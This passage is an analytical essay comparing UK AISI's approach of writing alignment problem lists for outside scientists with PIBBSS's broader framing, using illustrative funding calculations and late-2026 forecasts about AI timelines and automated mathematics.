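Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, made the case for this approach in a talk in October 2025. Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote the talk up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argues that people have put only on the order of a few thousand person-years into alignment, most of it into a handful of approaches. A new approach is therefore more likely to transform the field than it would be in a mature science.

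Irving's main example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. It rests on a few ideas, mainly that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Before people had these ideas, the problem looked hopeless. He hopes that a complexity theorist, economist, physicist or cognitive scientist will find something similar in alignment.

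The example shows that such breakthroughs happen, but not how often. People remember public-key cryptography because it worked, and many outsiders must have taken up hard problems and got nowhere. Irving accepts that every project AISI funds might fail. He argues that strong evidence of the problem's difficulty would still be useful, because governments could consider it when deciding how much time researchers need.

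Irving's more practical argument for writing problems down is that scientists respond to well-posed problems, and that many who know about alignment still do not know which problems are important or how their own tools apply. Fernando Rosas described much the same difficulty before the PIBBSS retreat. A newly worried economist can choose a problem to work on from a list, while the general framing mainly gives them a reason to think that such problems exist.

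Irving also defends simplification. Economists who assume perfectly rational agents and physicists who ignore friction both learn something by isolating one feature of a messy system. He asks only that researchers state what each simplified problem leaves out, and that someone then check the answer against real AI training. The same rule would suit contract theorists who begin by assuming a harmless agent.

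### What a list can miss

When people write a list of problems, their own research affects what they count as a problem. AISI's alignment team began with honesty and debate, and Irving helped invent debate as a training method. Debate appears in the economics list under both information and bounded rationality. If debate turns out not to work, some of the specialists who took up these problems will have worked on details of a method that nobody uses.

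UK AISI acknowledges that some disciplines have more detailed problems than others largely because of what its staff and collaborators have worked on. It welcomes proposals that are not on the list, and says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. That should stop the list from merely repeating what the field already believes, although AI safety researchers still decided which areas were underrated.

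One reader of AISI's agenda did not expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. The same reader noticed that AISI mostly wants researchers to define a vague notion exactly and then apply the definition, but some notions may be too large for that. One example is "systematic human error", because in a detailed enough model of a person almost every error is systematic. The reader thought researchers would also have to study how an AI system could safely learn such notions from people or other systems.

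The reply from AISI shows that the method can give theorists a problem they can start on right away. Researchers could assume that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of the questions they are asked, then design a debate that detects when errors in that share would be enough to reverse the answer and reports uncertainty in those cases. But this problem is much narrower than what the reader had in mind, and AISI admits that it still requires a big assumption about people.

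Gradual disempowerment is probably a larger omission. AISI funds research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that can happen without any AI system disobeying, so it fits neither question well. Two of them, Kulveit and Ammann, had spent years on general comparisons between AI and other complex systems. This is perhaps the best example of the general framing leading researchers to a risk that a list of technical problems would have left out, although neither came to AI risk as an outside recruit.

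### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show what the choice between the two approaches depends on. Suppose a funder has one place to fill and cares only about gaining people who would not otherwise work on AI risk and who then do relevant work:

value per place = share of counterfactual recruits × share whose work is relevant

For the general framing, the only available figure for the share of recruits who are counterfactual is PIBBSS's own estimate that its 2022 fellowship had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 of 20 fellows, or 0.6. For problem lists, a rough guess is that 0.4 of recruits are counterfactual, since people already in AI safety also win grants, and that 0.9 do relevant work, since the funder selects for it. Multiplying these guesses gives problem lists a value of 0.36. The general framing does better only if more than 0.6 of its recruits do relevant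 work, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Nobody has measured that share. PIBBSS judged its first cohort's projects by their success, which doesn't measure relevance because plenty of relevant research fails. The share should also cover only the counterfactual recruits, who may well drift more than fellows who already cared about AI risk. If they do, a figure for the whole cohort would be too high.

The result depends heavily on the counterfactual shares, and PIBBSS may have overestimated its own share. The next table shows the relevant share that the general framing would need under different assumptions, with the relevant share for problem lists kept at 0.9.

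| Counterfactual share under problem lists | Needed if the general framing has 0.6 counterfactual recruits | Needed if it has 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | Impossible |

Because the range is so wide, a funder would learn more by following up the rejected applicants of both programmes than by arguing further about the framing.

The calculation should also include mentors' time. Suppose one counterfactual recruit who does relevant work is worth 1, and mentoring subtracts 0.15 per place under the general framing, because recruits have to find a problem as well as solve it, and 0.05 under problem lists. The general framing now needs a relevant share of about 0.77. The true difference could be much smaller. AISI's sponsors each helped for four weeks, and 101 applicants were shortlisted for 60 grants, so each funded project took almost seven weeks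 of a sponsor's attention, before any help during the project itself. Most of the PIBBSS mentors surveyed thought their time well spent, so for them the net loss may have been close to zero.

The two programmes also fund very different amounts of work per place. PIBBSS spends about $30,000 on a fellow for three months, while the Alignment Project has about £450,000 for each project. But the ELLIS Institute says its grant will support five full-time researchers for two years, or 120 months of work. Even if that grant were the maximum of £1 million, it would come to about £8,300 a month per researcher, compared with $10,000 a month for a PIBBSS fellow. Neither programme looks clearly cheaper for the amount of research it buys.

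Rare, large successes could outweigh all of this. Suppose that 2 percent of the relevant recruits under the general framing make a discovery worth an extra 50, while 0.5 percent do so under problem lists. The average relevant recruit is then worth 2 under the general framing and 1.25 under problem lists. In that case, the general framing needs a relevant share of only about 0.38. If the two percentages are swapped, it needs a share of 0.96.

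People who choose their own questions may find something that no list contains, and Azoulay and colleagues' successful outsiders had chosen their own questions. But Irving's hope for a breakthrough like public-key cryptography depends on excellent theorists knowing exactly what they need to solve, and lists of specific problems seem better at attracting people like Bergemann and Morris.

The programmes' records cannot settle this. If every PIBBSS fellow had a 2 percent chance of a major discovery, a cohort of 20 would have a two-in-three chance of producing none, and all 73 alumni together would have about a 23 percent chance of producing none. A funder who believes in rare successes therefore has to rely on judgement for years, and could easily use the prospect of a rare success to excuse a programme that is not working.

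### Less time, and machines that solve stated problems

Forecasts from late 2026 count against slow programmes of either kind. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed, who interviewed him for a podcast.

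On that schedule, the usual path from outside scientist to productive alignment researcher looks very long. The Alignment Project made its first awards about seven months after launch, and a two-year grant from February 2026 runs until early 2028. A PIBBSS fellowship lasts three months, but a fellow who arrives with a general parallel between their field and alignment may need another year or two to find a good problem and learn enough machine learning to work on it.

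Short timelines probably hurt problem lists less than the general framing, because specialists can start with tools they already have. Suppose a recruit's work has a 70 percent chance of being ready in time under problem lists and 50 percent under the general framing. The relevant share that the general framing needs then rises from 0.6 to 0.84. Forecasts of short timelines could be wrong, and governments might slow AI development, so a funder has some reason to keep supporting people who will do their best work in the 2030s. But spending most of the money on them would be hard to justify.

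Progress in AI mathematics may have the opposite effect. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in 11.

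The problems AISI wants to write for theorists are of much the same type, since they are exact, separate, and understandable without knowledge of the whole field. If AI can solve many of them, a recruit who can only solve stated problems adds less than before, and more of what people can still contribute may come from finding problems. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in alignment research.

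Irving's latest move fits the inference. In 2026, he and several AISI colleagues founded a nonprofit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The founders plan to automate much of their research, and write that the hard part is judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They also expect new ideas and research directions to be especially valuable if automation succeeds.

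This could favour the general framing, whose supporters hope that outsiders will notice problems that insiders have missed. If AI halved the value of solving listed problems and left the value of finding new ones unchanged, the general framing would need a relevant share of only 0.3, provided that its recruits find new problems, which is hard to do. Good judgement about problems usually comes from long experience, and a political scientist's experience is of political problems. Someone like Bergemann or Morris, who has spent decades choosing the right model of a strategic situation, may be more useful for finding new problems than a newcomer with a broad analogy or a specialist who waits for a list. AI systems may also learn to choose problems well, which is one of Resolution's aims.

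Writing problems clearly may also become more valuable, because the same problem statement can be given to both an economist and an AI system. But fewer people may now be trying to recruit economists this way. Resolution does not plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders worry that they will reduce opportunities for young researchers. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy that is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Only a small part of the grant is for research outside Resolution.
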